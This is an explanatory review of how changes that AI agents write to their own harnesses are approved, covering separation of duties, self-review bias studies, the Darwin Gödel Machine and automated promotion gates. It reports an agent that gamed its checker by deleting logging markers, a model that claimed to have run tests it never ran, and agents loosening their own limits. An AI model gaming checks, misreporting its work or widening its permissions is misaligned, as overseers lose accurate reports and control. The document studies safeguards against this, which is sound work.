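# Who may promote code that an AI agent writes for itself: human and automated approval

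## What does it mean to promote an agent's own code?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a command line, in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next choice. Engineers call the instructions, tools and code around the model its harness. Much of a harness is text and code, which language models can write. An agent can therefore write changes to the harness that shapes its own later behaviour, which is called self-modification.

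*BOXBOX* (2026), a study of harness self-improvement on long-running performance-optimisation tasks, describes an agent that ran its commands in a shell, the text interface to an operating system. When the shell exited, the harness raised an exception, an error that stops a program unless other code handles it. A harness edit replaced the exception with code that recovers the terminal. Someone, or some program, still has to decide whether later runs will use that edit. It could keep every run that loses its shell going, or it could hide crashes that the operators needed to know about. Until that decision, the edit is a candidate. Promotion is the step that turns a candidate into live, lasting behaviour.

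### What an agent can change

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the parts an agent can alter into the model itself, its context (instructions and long-term memory), its tools, and the architecture that organises them. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, arrange 108 published methods in a similar order, from stored knowledge through the harness to the model's parameters, and observe that changes generally become harder to attribute or reverse the closer they are to the parameters. An approver therefore needs to know whether a change can be read as a diff, a list of the exact lines added and removed, and whether it can be removed without disturbing the rest. The examples for prompts, tools and harness code below come from *BOXBOX*.

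| Surface | Example of a change | Readable as a diff? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and rules | A note that a project needs a particular test command | Yes, as plain text | Usually, by deleting or restoring the entry |
| Prompts | An instruction to measure old and new versions alternately when a gain is close to noise | Yes, as plain text | Yes, by restoring the earlier wording |
| Tools and skills | A longer wait inside the command tool, so that the model spends fewer turns waiting | Yes, as text or code | The file, yes; later skills may have copied from it |
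| Harness code | A new routine that compacts the agent's context once messages pile up | Yes, as code | Yes, together with any stored state the code altered |
| Weights | Further training on the agent's own coding sessions | No | Only by restoring a whole earlier model |

Even a short diff to an agent's harness can affect many tasks. Zhou and colleagues contrast a misleading memory, which affects the tasks that retrieve it, with a changed rule about when to stop or what to validate, which can affect every task that passes through the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that harness changes need stronger governance than ordinary code repair, because the harness controls the agents that do the later work.

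Changes to weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, are hard to review and hard to undo individually. Comparing two sets of weights produces an enormous list of altered numbers, and no reviewer can tell from it how the model will behave. Engineers can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the earlier weights, but this also removes every other change bundled into the newer version. Zhou and colleagues catalogued 14 representative products as of September 2026 and found none that publicly documents updating its deployed model's weights from a user's repository. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises treating such updates as out of scope for production systems. In products, promotion therefore currently applies to text and code.

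### From proposal to rollback

In *RegHarness* (2026), where agents control robots by writing code, sub-agents diagnose every failed trial in a batch by reading its full log and frames and identifying the earliest step and mechanism that failed. They then write each proposed refinement into a new copy of the code, behind a switch that is off by default. The human authors choose which switches to turn on before they freeze the code and evaluate it. In the third of five rounds, they turned on 41 of 55, so the other 14 refinements were in the code but had no effect on behaviour.

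The diagnosis may be wrong, and there may not even have been a failure to diagnose. Zhou and colleagues cite a study called *Phantom Guardrails*, in which a proposer installed a guardrail against a nonexistent violation in 15 of 60 runs when harmless input resembled a familiar rule, and in no runs when the input was featureless.

The next stage is a trial, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without touching real files or users. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that a candidate must already be in force for a trial to measure anything. In their paper, *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, an outside gate decides which of an agent's rules persist. A candidate on trial is therefore already live to a limited extent, and promotion widens its scope (which users, projects and tasks it touches) and extends its duration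 (one replayed task, the rest of a session, or every session from now on).

Promotion can happen in stages. In DeepSeek Harness, one of the products in Zhou and colleagues' catalogue, a developer or an agent can load a temporary plugin into a running system, watch what it does, and later save it into a preset for new sessions. If the trial runs on real work rather than copies of old tasks, the people who depend on that work bear the risk of a bad plugin before anyone has permanently approved it.

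The trial can easily yield evidence about the wrong thing. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, every test passes, and the agent stores a general debugging rule from the experience. The passing tests support the fix, but they don't show whether the rule will help with the next bug. Zhou and colleagues argue that only a comparison with the unmodified agent, on tasks that weren't used to produce the rule, can show that.

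Their formula for the decision itself comes, in simpler notation, to

$$S_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} S + c & \text{when } G(c, v, p, r) = 1 \\ S & \text{when } G(c, v, p, r) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the agent's lasting state, $c$ the candidate, $S + c$ the state with the candidate applied, and $G$ the gate. The gate takes into account $v$, a summary of the validation, $p$, a record of where the candidate came from and on whose authority, and $r$, the scope in which the agent may reuse it. If the gate returns 1, the change goes in; otherwise everything stays as it was. The gate may be an automatic check, a person, an organisation's policy or a mixture.

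Zhou and colleagues think products often combine several decisions that this formula covers: what to propose, whether the evidence applies beyond the case that produced it, who may change shared state, and which users, repositories or branches receive the change. A team could accept the evidence for a new rule and still limit the rule to one project.

The next step is execution, in which an account or program writes the file, merges the code or loads the plugin. There may be a delay before execution and another before the change takes effect, for instance until the next session starts.

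After promotion, the change still needs monitoring because the conditions that justified it can lapse. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compared ways of managing the lessons that an agent accumulates. Promoting lessons to standing rules produced one of the smaller average gains, which the paper attributes to rules that stayed in place after the solution had changed. *SkillFlow* (2026) similarly reports that incorrect early skills can keep degrading later performance.

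According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents for the physical world, neither the skill-building system ASPIRE nor the earlier agent Voyager has a step that retires library entries, and ASPIRE checks an entry only once, at admission. An agent also may not keep its own library current. The paper describes a test built from 105 software releases, each of which left some skills out of date. The best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating them, on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms.

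Rollback, the withdrawal of a promoted change, can be as simple as deleting a line, but it becomes harder once later work builds on that line. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that removing the original harmful skills may recover only part of the lost performance, because later skills have inherited their errors. They also describe a malicious skill that remained after its source was deleted because the agent had copied it into its own skills. They therefore want a rollback to restore the indexes, dependencies and presets that a change produced, along with the visible file.

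### Proposer, approver and executor

The proposer is the model or agent that wrote the candidate. The approver is the person or system whose decision allows the promotion, and the executor is the account or program that carries it out.

In *Auto Memory*, an experimental feature of Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI, an agent proposes changes, the user approves them, and ordinary software makes them. The agent runs in the background and reads transcripts of past sessions that have been idle for at least three hours. It drafts memory updates as diffs and reusable procedures as skill files, and leaves them in an inbox. It cannot directly edit the active memory files, the settings or the credentials. The user reads each draft and chooses whether to apply, promote or discard it. A promoted skill becomes available in the next session.

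In other products, the agent both writes and promotes material for its own later use. Claude Code's *How Claude remembers your project* describes notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, and that load at the start of every later conversation. The safeguard is that the user can read and edit these notes afterwards, instead of approving them beforehand. Nous Research says its *Hermes Agent* goes beyond notes to skills, which it creates autonomously and improves during use.

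Research systems show the same range. *ModularRSI* (2026) prompts the agent that writes a harness change to also validate it, commit it and declare the task complete. A commit records a version of the code that a search procedure can still discard later, so committing a change does not always promote it.

In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), the user must approve the first version of the harness, and an automated gate approves later ones. The model patches the harness scripts by itself, and each candidate has to compile, pass a quick test on five cases and then run the full validation set, where the gate compares its accuracy with that of the best earlier version. The user has, in effect, approved a starting point and a procedure, and will not see the individual changes unless they look for them.

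Organisations have long used separation of duties, the rule that no party may complete a sensitive task alone. A familiar example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Banks apply the rule to transactions under the name maker-checker, where one employee creates a payment and another authorises it.

Software teams keep a program's files, with the history of every change, in a shared repository. A developer works on a branch, which is a parallel copy, and then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to examine the diff and accept it. This examination is called code review, and at least one reviewer must be someone other than the author. If the reviewers agree, somebody merges the branch into the shared code.

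Branch protection is a group of repository settings that block a merge until the required approvals and automatic checks are in place. Without it, a developer with sufficient permissions can merge code that nobody has reviewed, even if the team's custom is to review code first.

All of this also applies to agents, since much of what they change about themselves is files in a repository. One agent can easily fill all three roles. If its account has write access to an unprotected repository, it can write a change to its own harness and merge it, with or without a pull request, and the history will show the same account at every step. A second account helps only if a different person or system controls it, because two accounts running the same agent would satisfy a rule that merely counts accounts.

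### Approving an action and approving a lasting change

Many agents already ask a person for permission, but usually for something narrower than promotion. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI* entry records that the agent needs the user's approval to run shell commands or edit files. Each approval covers a single action. If the agent asks to delete a folder of temporary files, for example, the user can see the command and the task it belongs to, and the permission expires once the command has run.

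Now suppose the agent proposes a rule to delete the temporary files and try again whenever a test fails. To judge the rule, the user has to imagine future tasks, including one where those files hold the only trace of what went wrong. Approving the rule is promotion approval, which covers every time the rule will apply.

Approving a single action can carry as much risk as approving a promotion, or more. One command can permanently destroy a database, while a bad rule may be removable in seconds. Promotion differs in that the promoted code keeps influencing the agent's later choices, regardless of how much damage any one of them does.

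The two kinds of approval can also coincide. Besides using the inbox, Gemini CLI's agent can edit the memory file directly when a user explicitly tells it to remember something. A user who permits such an edit approves both an action and a lasting change, though the user was asked about a file.

Promoting a note does not necessarily loosen the controls on an agent's actions. Claude Code treats the notes it loads as context and does not enforce them. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a user has to install a hook, which is a check that runs before the agent uses a tool. A bad note can make the agent attempt the wrong command more often, but the hook will still block it, provided the agent cannot rewrite the hook.

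A reviewer's record at catching dangerous commands is weak evidence of how often that reviewer would catch a bad rule, because the reviewer sees a command in context but has to judge a rule without most of its context.

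## Why should a model not promote its own output?

There are four arguments against letting a model promote its own output, and they do not all rule out the same thing. Self-approval would have advantages, however. It would save time and money, and the proposer usually has more information about a candidate than any reviewer does. It has just read the files, seen the test fail and written the repair, while a reviewer starts from the diff.

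| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | A model that overlooks a fault while writing is likely to overlook it again while checking. A promoted fault affects later tasks. | Something without the model's blind spots should check the change. |
| Gaming the check | A proposer optimised on a score gains from anything that raises it. Satisfying the check can be easier than serving its purpose. | The proposer should not control the check. |
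| Wider permissions | Files and settings hold the limits on an agent. An agent that can promote changes to them can loosen the limits. | The proposer should not be able to promote changes to its own limits. |
| Nobody to vouch | Other people rely on a promoted change. The proposer's own report is not independent evidence that the change is sound. | Someone else must be able to confirm what the change does. |

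### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned separation of duties into a formal model for computer systems. Military computer security then focused mainly on secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses depend more on integrity, meaning that records stay correct despite mistakes and fraud. Their paper prompted a meeting of specialists that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* credits the meeting with laying a foundation for further work on defining integrity.

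In the model, users can change protected data only by running programs that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another. A bank clerk, for example, cannot overwrite a balance but can run the program that posts a payment and adjusts both accounts by the same amount. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Outside input is untrusted, and a certified program must accept or reject it. Each program must also log enough for someone to reconstruct what it did.

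The list of who can use a program must follow separation of duties, and the model also separates certifying a program from running it. Only a program's certifier may change its list, and the certifier may not run the program. A clerk who could do both could certify a program that pays the clerk, then run it.

For a self-modifying agent, the live harness is the protected data, a candidate is untrusted input, and the promotion program is the certified procedure. The agent may submit a candidate and, if the list allows it, start the promotion program. It is not allowed to decide what that program checks or who can use it. Under this security model, a person therefore doesn't have to approve every change, but someone other than the agent must have certified the procedure.

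### Do a model's errors recur when it checks itself?

Whether a model is checking "itself" depends partly on how "itself" is defined. The checker could be the model in the conversation that produced the change, the same model in a new conversation, or a related model from the same developer.

A model appears to judge its own code least reliably in the conversation where it wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then compared the ratings with test results. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.99 when a model saw its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when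 it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The drop came mostly from inflated ratings for patches that failed.

In one security test, the same effect made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented hostile instructions hidden in the code. The effect depended on whether the patch appeared in the model's own side of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The tasks were short, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes some of the ten models they tested.

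Having a model review its output in a fresh session is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) ran 900 reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are real. The model that had produced the material scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, which is not a significant difference. The experiment may miss part of the problem, because the errors were planted rather than made by the model itself. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a clearer advantage for fresh sessions.

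Two other studies used models' natural mistakes. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models modernise old code and then judge whether their new version behaved like the original. In 262 cases it did not, and the model wrongly judged that it did in 83 of these (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. Models that made fewer errors were not reliably better at catching them. The model that changed the code's behaviour most often, in 65% of cases, caught all of its errors.

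*Broken by Default* (2026) is evidence against the shared-errors argument. It tested whether models could find vulnerabilities in their own code, using 89 pieces in which a theorem prover had confirmed a security flaw. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (78.7%), so they could evidently identify flaws that they had failed to avoid when writing the code. But every piece of code in the test was vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored perfectly.

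If a model reviews its own code poorly, that is a reason to use another reviewer only if the other reviewer is better. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another model on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and returned either the draft or a corrected version.

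| Writer | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, but Claude's review improved them more. Claude's drafts got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, because GPT-5.5 repaired 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. A different reviewer is useful only if it is competent, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) suggests that competent reviewers are scarce. Ten current models each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, strict reviewers rejected 41–58% of the correct ones, and no model distinguished correct from wrong well enough to serve as an approval gate.

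Different models miss somewhat different things, so using a reviewer model from another developer reduces shared errors without removing them. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its difference from the first model. Song also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analyzed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors.

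Models may also favour their own work, which is a different problem from missing an error. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared model judges with human raters and with unrelated judges, and found that most favoured output from their own model or family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias in code grading too, and it was stronger where the judge recognised its own output. Hiding the author only partly removes the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced it by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it came back when they removed more of the differences in style.

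Other results suggest that apparent self-preference is a preference for style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's code 63–64% of the time when judging the same pairs. Claude's preference was mostly for documented code, and no significant self-preference remained after the researchers normalised the code. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also detected no added preference for a judge's own model, although it cites a study of four model families in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

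This bias probably matters less for promotion than for ranking models. A gate usually compares an agent's new version with its previous one, and if the same model wrote both, the bias favours neither. It matters more when a machine-written rule would replace one written by a person.

These studies support checking a change with something other than the session that wrote it, but they do not support barring a model from reviewing its own work, because self-review sometimes catches most of the errors. How many it catches varies so much between models that a team would have to test its own model on the mistakes that model naturally makes before relying on self-review.

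### The opposing case: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Some research systems keep their own changes without anyone's approval. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), alters its own tools while working on a software issue. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps whole new versions of itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with benchmark results.

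The search begins with an archive that holds one simple coding agent, built on a model whose weights never change. Each round then runs as follows:

1. An outer program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
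4. The outer program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. No person approved each version, though the researchers monitored the changes and the archive preserved each agent's ancestry.

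A good reason for leaving people out of this loop is that an approver might reject the wrong diffs. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents, and a reviewer who required improvement at every step would have rejected them. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each new agent had to build on the latest working version, results were worse. Speed is a weaker reason, since a run took about two weeks and a person could read 80 diffs in that time.

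However, joining the archive is a very limited kind of promotion. It allows an agent to be used as a parent for new agents inside a sandbox, and the researchers did not deploy any of the agents in real development work. They also chose the benchmarks, and the agents could not edit the rules for selecting parents or maintaining the archive. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the researchers certified the procedure and the agents worked within it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a person must approve every change, but its agents did not approve their own changes.

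The same paper contains the clearest case of an agent gaming its check. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a fault in which the model printed invented tool results instead of using the tool. An automatic checker scored each version using markers that the agent's code placed in its logs. One version reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications, but the fault was still there. That version had stopped producing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Another version made real progress on the fault but scored 1.67.

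The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible. Hiding the code was not enough because the check still relied on something the agent could edit. The proposer must therefore be unable to change either the check or the data the check reads.

Independence does not solve the whole problem, because a separate gate based only on the score would have favored the version that cheated. Even a score earned without cheating can measure the wrong thing. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that an agent's benchmark performance is a poor match for its potential to improve itself. They judge an agent by how well its descendants perform.

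*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that generates their future modifications. The researchers kept the evaluation fixed throughout, and in the main experiments they also fixed the selection of parents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. The system also improved at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and at designing rewards for simulated robots. The agents did not need control over their own evaluation to make these gains.

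### Permissions and evidence

Suppose an agent's settings forbid network access, and the agent keeps failing tasks because it can't download a package. It proposes a harness change that allows network access during installation. The change is sensible and passes every test. But if the agent can also promote the change, it can remove the limit whenever it has a reason to. Later candidates then start from looser limits, perhaps including looser limits on promotion itself. Clark and Wilson's rule that only the certifier may change the list of permitted users prevents this.

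Unlike the argument from shared errors, this one applies however accurate the model is. An excellent review record doesn't justify letting a model remove its own limits, because the limits are there in case the model stops performing as well. The argument's force depends on what the candidate can affect. If the promotion program can write only to a folder of notes, and the permissions are stored elsewhere, a promoted note can't grant the agent anything. Letting an agent tighten its own limits doesn't pose this risk either, but something other than the agent has to confirm that the change tightens them.

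The argument that nobody can vouch for the change is about evidence. The fault that the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to cure illustrates it. In one log, the model wrote that it had run six tests and that all had passed, and it explained what each one verified, but it had not run any. Someone who relied on that report would have promoted an untested change, even if the model did not intend to deceive.

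Researchers can have the same difficulty with their own records. In Song's study, the session that hosted the experiment wrote up the results of the baseline reviews, and no raw model output survives. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were genuine output and excluded the run.

A test log is much better evidence when a program outside the agent runs the tests and writes the log. Independent checking does not always require approval in advance. Someone can inspect a reversible change after it goes live, as users can with the notes Claude Code writes. Someone can also certify the procedure instead of each change, as in the Clark-Wilson model. Neither is possible if the agent both promotes the change and keeps the only record of it.

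### Where a ban is justified

The permissions argument supports an absolute ban only for some changes. An agent should never promote a change to its own permissions, the promotion program, or the list of who may approve. The ban should also cover the scoring code and everything it reads, because an agent could change them to game its score, and the logs, because they are needed as evidence. These restrictions would still be justified with a better model.

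For other notes, prompts and tools, the arguments support only an independent check. A program can do the check, and the model's own review can contribute to it. A team that wants the model's opinion should ask for it in a fresh session, which takes almost no extra effort and avoids the loss that Khullar and colleagues measured.

Whether a reviewer counts as independent of the proposing model depends on the risk. If the risk is that both make the same errors, independence is a matter of degree, and a model from another developer is usually more independent than a second copy of the proposer. If the risk concerns permissions, it doesn't matter whether the two share weights. A second copy of the proposer is separate as long as neither copy can change what the other is allowed to do, but a different model is not separate if the proposer controls its account.

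## How does an automated gate decide whether a change may stay?

An automated gate runs the agent with the proposed change, compares the results with earlier ones, and applies a fixed rule to the difference. The main difficulty is choosing the comparison. An agent usually proposes a change because something went wrong, and the change can fix that failure but break tasks the agent could already do. The obvious test, checking whether the same failure recurs, would miss this.

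Tayebati and colleagues' self-healing harness tests for both. It is worth studying in detail because their paper reports every threshold and the verdict counts.

### Detect, Notice, Heal, Validate

The harness surrounds an ordinary agent and does not change its model weights. The changes are made to a collection of written rules that the agent can look up as it works, such as an instruction to check a file path before deleting anything.

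| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An evaluation service scores each turn, and the harness looks for a stall or a drop | The harness |
| Notice | The harness files a notice of the problem in a workspace outside the conversation | The harness, though the agent chooses whether to read it |
| Heal | The agent inspects the log of the failure and writes a rule to prevent it | The agent |
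| Validate | The gate tests the rule, then promotes or retires it | The harness |

After each turn, the evaluation service scores task completion and coherence from 0 to 1. A low score alone has no consequence, since the agent may be halfway through a long task. But if ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score is still below 0.5, or if a score drops more than 0.15 below its best, the harness checks whether the agent's latest turn called the right tools with the right arguments. If that check also finds a failure, the harness saves the session so that the gate can replay it later. Otherwise the agent still gets a notice, but the session cannot be used as evidence for a lasting change.

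The agent decides what rule to write and where to file it, and it can withdraw rules, but it cannot edit the evaluation service, the gate, the saved sessions or the record of promotions. Tayebati and colleagues assume an agent that doesn't try to get around these limits, so their results don't show how well the limits would hold against one that did. That depends on how the operators enforce the limits.

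### The admission test

To test a rule, the gate replays up to five saved sessions with the rule in force. At most three are failure cases, which match the problem that the rule addresses. At most two are protected cases, in which the agent did well on at least one metric. The evaluation service scores each replay, and the gate subtracts the score from when the harness first saved the session. Write $\Delta_j(s)$ for the resulting change in metric $j$ on session $s$, and $t$ for the target metric, the one that the rule should improve. The gate promotes the rule if

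$$\Delta_t(s) \ge 0.05 \quad \text{for at least one failure case } s$$

and

$$\Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \quad \text{for every replayed session } s \text{ and every metric } j.$$

The second condition takes precedence, so a single drop of 0.05 or more leads to rejection, however large the improvement elsewhere. This also applies to the failure cases. A rule that improves one metric of a failed session is still rejected if it lowers another by that much.

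In a hypothetical case, an agent that handles orders for an online shop cancels the wrong order. It proposes a rule to review the customer's full order history before any cancellation. The gate replays the failed session and a protected one, in which a customer with a single order wanted to cancel it quickly.

| Replayed session | Metric | Before | With the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure: wrong order cancelled | Tool correctness (target) | 0.41 | 0.53 | +0.12 |
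| Protected: quick cancellation | Task completion | 0.90 | 0.83 | −0.07 |

The rule passes the first condition, because 0.12 is more than 0.05. It fails the second, because a loss of 0.07 is outside the margin, so the gate retires the rule. If the loss had been 0.04, the gate would have promoted it. A gate that averaged the two changes would have calculated an average gain of 0.025 and promoted the rule. The agent could still propose a narrower rule, for example one that applies only when the customer has several open orders.

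The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such condition, so a new agent could join its archive even if it had lost abilities its parent had.

The gate's target metric is a direct measure of success if the operators supply one. Otherwise it is the metric named in the rule, or the metric that triggered the notice if the rule names none. If the agent fills in the metric named in the rule, it has some say in what counts as improvement for its own proposal. The condition on losses limits the damage, because it covers every metric.

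The other is the margin, which Tayebati and colleagues set at 0.05 for every benchmark without testing how another value would change the verdicts. A loss of 0.04 may be tolerable in an agent that helps shoppers but unacceptable in one that screens credit applications.

### What the gate rejected

The experiment had 16 pairs of runs, one for each combination of four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) and four task sets. In each pair, the model worked through the same tasks in the same order, once with the harness and once without it, with four attempts at each task. The task sets were AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps; Terminal-Bench, where they use the command line; and the airline and retail sets of τ²-bench, which consist of customer-service conversations.

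Across these runs the agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the harness promoted 1,244 and retired 1,062. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had improved its target but harmed behaviour that previously worked. The other 172 had not improved the target. Some of the harm was severe, including a fall of 0.60 in task completion.

The 55% depends partly on how many useless rules the agents happened to write, so it is less informative than the share of helpful rules that caused damage elsewhere. Replay found 631 rules that improved their target. It promoted 420 of them, but the other 211, one in three, damaged something else. A gate that checked only the original failure would have admitted all 631.

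The true proportion could be higher or lower. It could be higher because the gate replayed at most two protected cases and did not select them for relevance to the rule. For example, the gate might test a rule about refunds on two protected sessions about changing an address, and it would miss any harm to refunds.

A protected case's score could be lower on replay because agents don't perform identically twice. Protected cases are chosen for their good scores, some of which are partly luck, so a second attempt will tend to score a little worse even with no new rule. The gate doesn't correct for this by also replaying the session without the rule. Five sessions and four metrics also give 20 chances for a random drop of 0.05, and one such drop is enough to reject the rule. The harness saved the failure cases because they had gone badly, partly through bad luck, so they will tend to score a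 little better on replay and make a new rule look more effective than it is. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a repeated replay would reach the same verdict.

The scores come mostly from model judges, through an evaluation tool that Tayebati also developed. During development, the judges penalised agents for using the harness's own read-only tools. The judges blamed such tool calls in 14% of the written explanations that the researchers sampled, and they gave 31 spurious scores of zero. After the researchers revised the judges' instructions, these figures fell to 0.17% and one. In a working gate, such an error would distort promotions until somebody read the explanations. The final comparison of the agents is less exposed to this error because it uses the benchmarks' own graders.

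### Replay and forward trial

Replay requires a saved session that the harness can run again. If there isn't one, or if three replay attempts have been inconclusive, the gate uses a forward trial. It applies the rule for the next three sessions and counts how many show the same type of failure. The rule passes if the failure disappears or if its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points from its earlier rate. If there is no earlier history, the gate assumes the earlier rate was 100%.

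A trial on three new sessions is a much weaker test. Those sessions involve different tasks from the earlier ones, so the failure may disappear because the tasks were easier. The trial also has no protected cases, so it cannot show whether the change harms anything else.

It is also easy to pass by luck. Suppose a failure occurs in half of all sessions and the agent proposes a rule that has no effect. With no history, the rule passes unless all three sessions fail, so its chance of promotion is

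$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875.$$

Even if the harness used the true rate of 50%, the useless rule would have a 50% chance of passing, because at most one of the three sessions would fail half the time.

On Terminal-Bench, for example, the harness could not replay sessions because each replay would have required rebuilding the whole task environment, so the forward trial was the only test. The agents proposed 70 rules in the four runs, and the gate promoted all 70 and retired none.

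In the airline runs, the researchers had set the maximum length of a replay in agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages, so many replays stopped before they reached the behaviour in question. A gate can continue to accept or reject changes even when its test doesn't reach the behaviour it is supposed to check.

The forward trial was used well beyond Terminal-Bench and settled 1,503 of the 2,306 verdicts, including 824 of the 1,244 promotions. Replay settled the other 803 (420 promotions and 383 rejections). About two-thirds of the rules that became permanent had therefore never passed a test for collateral harm. If replay found such harm in a third of the rules that fixed their target, some of the 824 rules promoted by forward trial probably cause it too.

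### How much evidence is enough?

Other studies confirm that changes often break what already worked, and suggest better ways to measure this. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the gate of SkillOpt, a system that repeatedly edits an agent's written instructions. SkillOpt keeps an edit if it raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. Across five benchmarks and four models, the accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent had already solved.

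An average score hides the tasks an edit breaks because gains offset losses. If an edit repairs ten tasks and breaks nine, the average rises. Choosing edits by their average score also favours lucky ones. When many candidates have noisy scores, the highest score is probably too high, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

The gate that Wang and colleagues propose compares the old and new versions task by task. Let $w$ be the number of tasks that the edit repairs and $\ell$ the number it breaks. Tasks with the same result both times don't count. The gate then asks how probable it is that an edit with no real benefit would do at least this well:

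$$p = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(w+\ell,\, q) \ge w\right], \qquad q = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n, q)$ is the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $\lambda$ is the number of repairs needed to make up for one broken task. With $\lambda = 1$, the coin is fair. Eight repairs and no breakages then give $p = 1/256$, or 0.4%, which is good evidence. Five repairs and three breakages give 36%, which is weak evidence even though the average has improved. With $\lambda = 2$, eight repairs and no breakages give 3.9%, which is weaker evidence than the same result gives with $\lambda = 1$. The gate accepts an edit if $p$ is below a chosen level, the repairs outweigh the breakages, and the share of solved tasks that the edit breaks is below a cap.

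By this measure, the evidence in the self-healing harness is weak. One repaired session and none harmed gives $p = 0.5$, while five repaired out of five gives $p = 0.031$. The comparison is only approximate, because the harness uses graded scores and Wang and colleagues' test requires pass-or-fail results. Five sessions could meet the conventional 5% threshold only if all five improved, so a team that wants statistical confidence needs many more replays.

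The new gate reduced the share of edits that broke existing abilities in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and left it unchanged in the other. The final score was higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing individual tasks accounted for 6.20 of those points, and the significance test for the other 2.53. A team that finds the significance test too difficult can therefore get most of the benefit by listing which tasks a change fixes and which it breaks.

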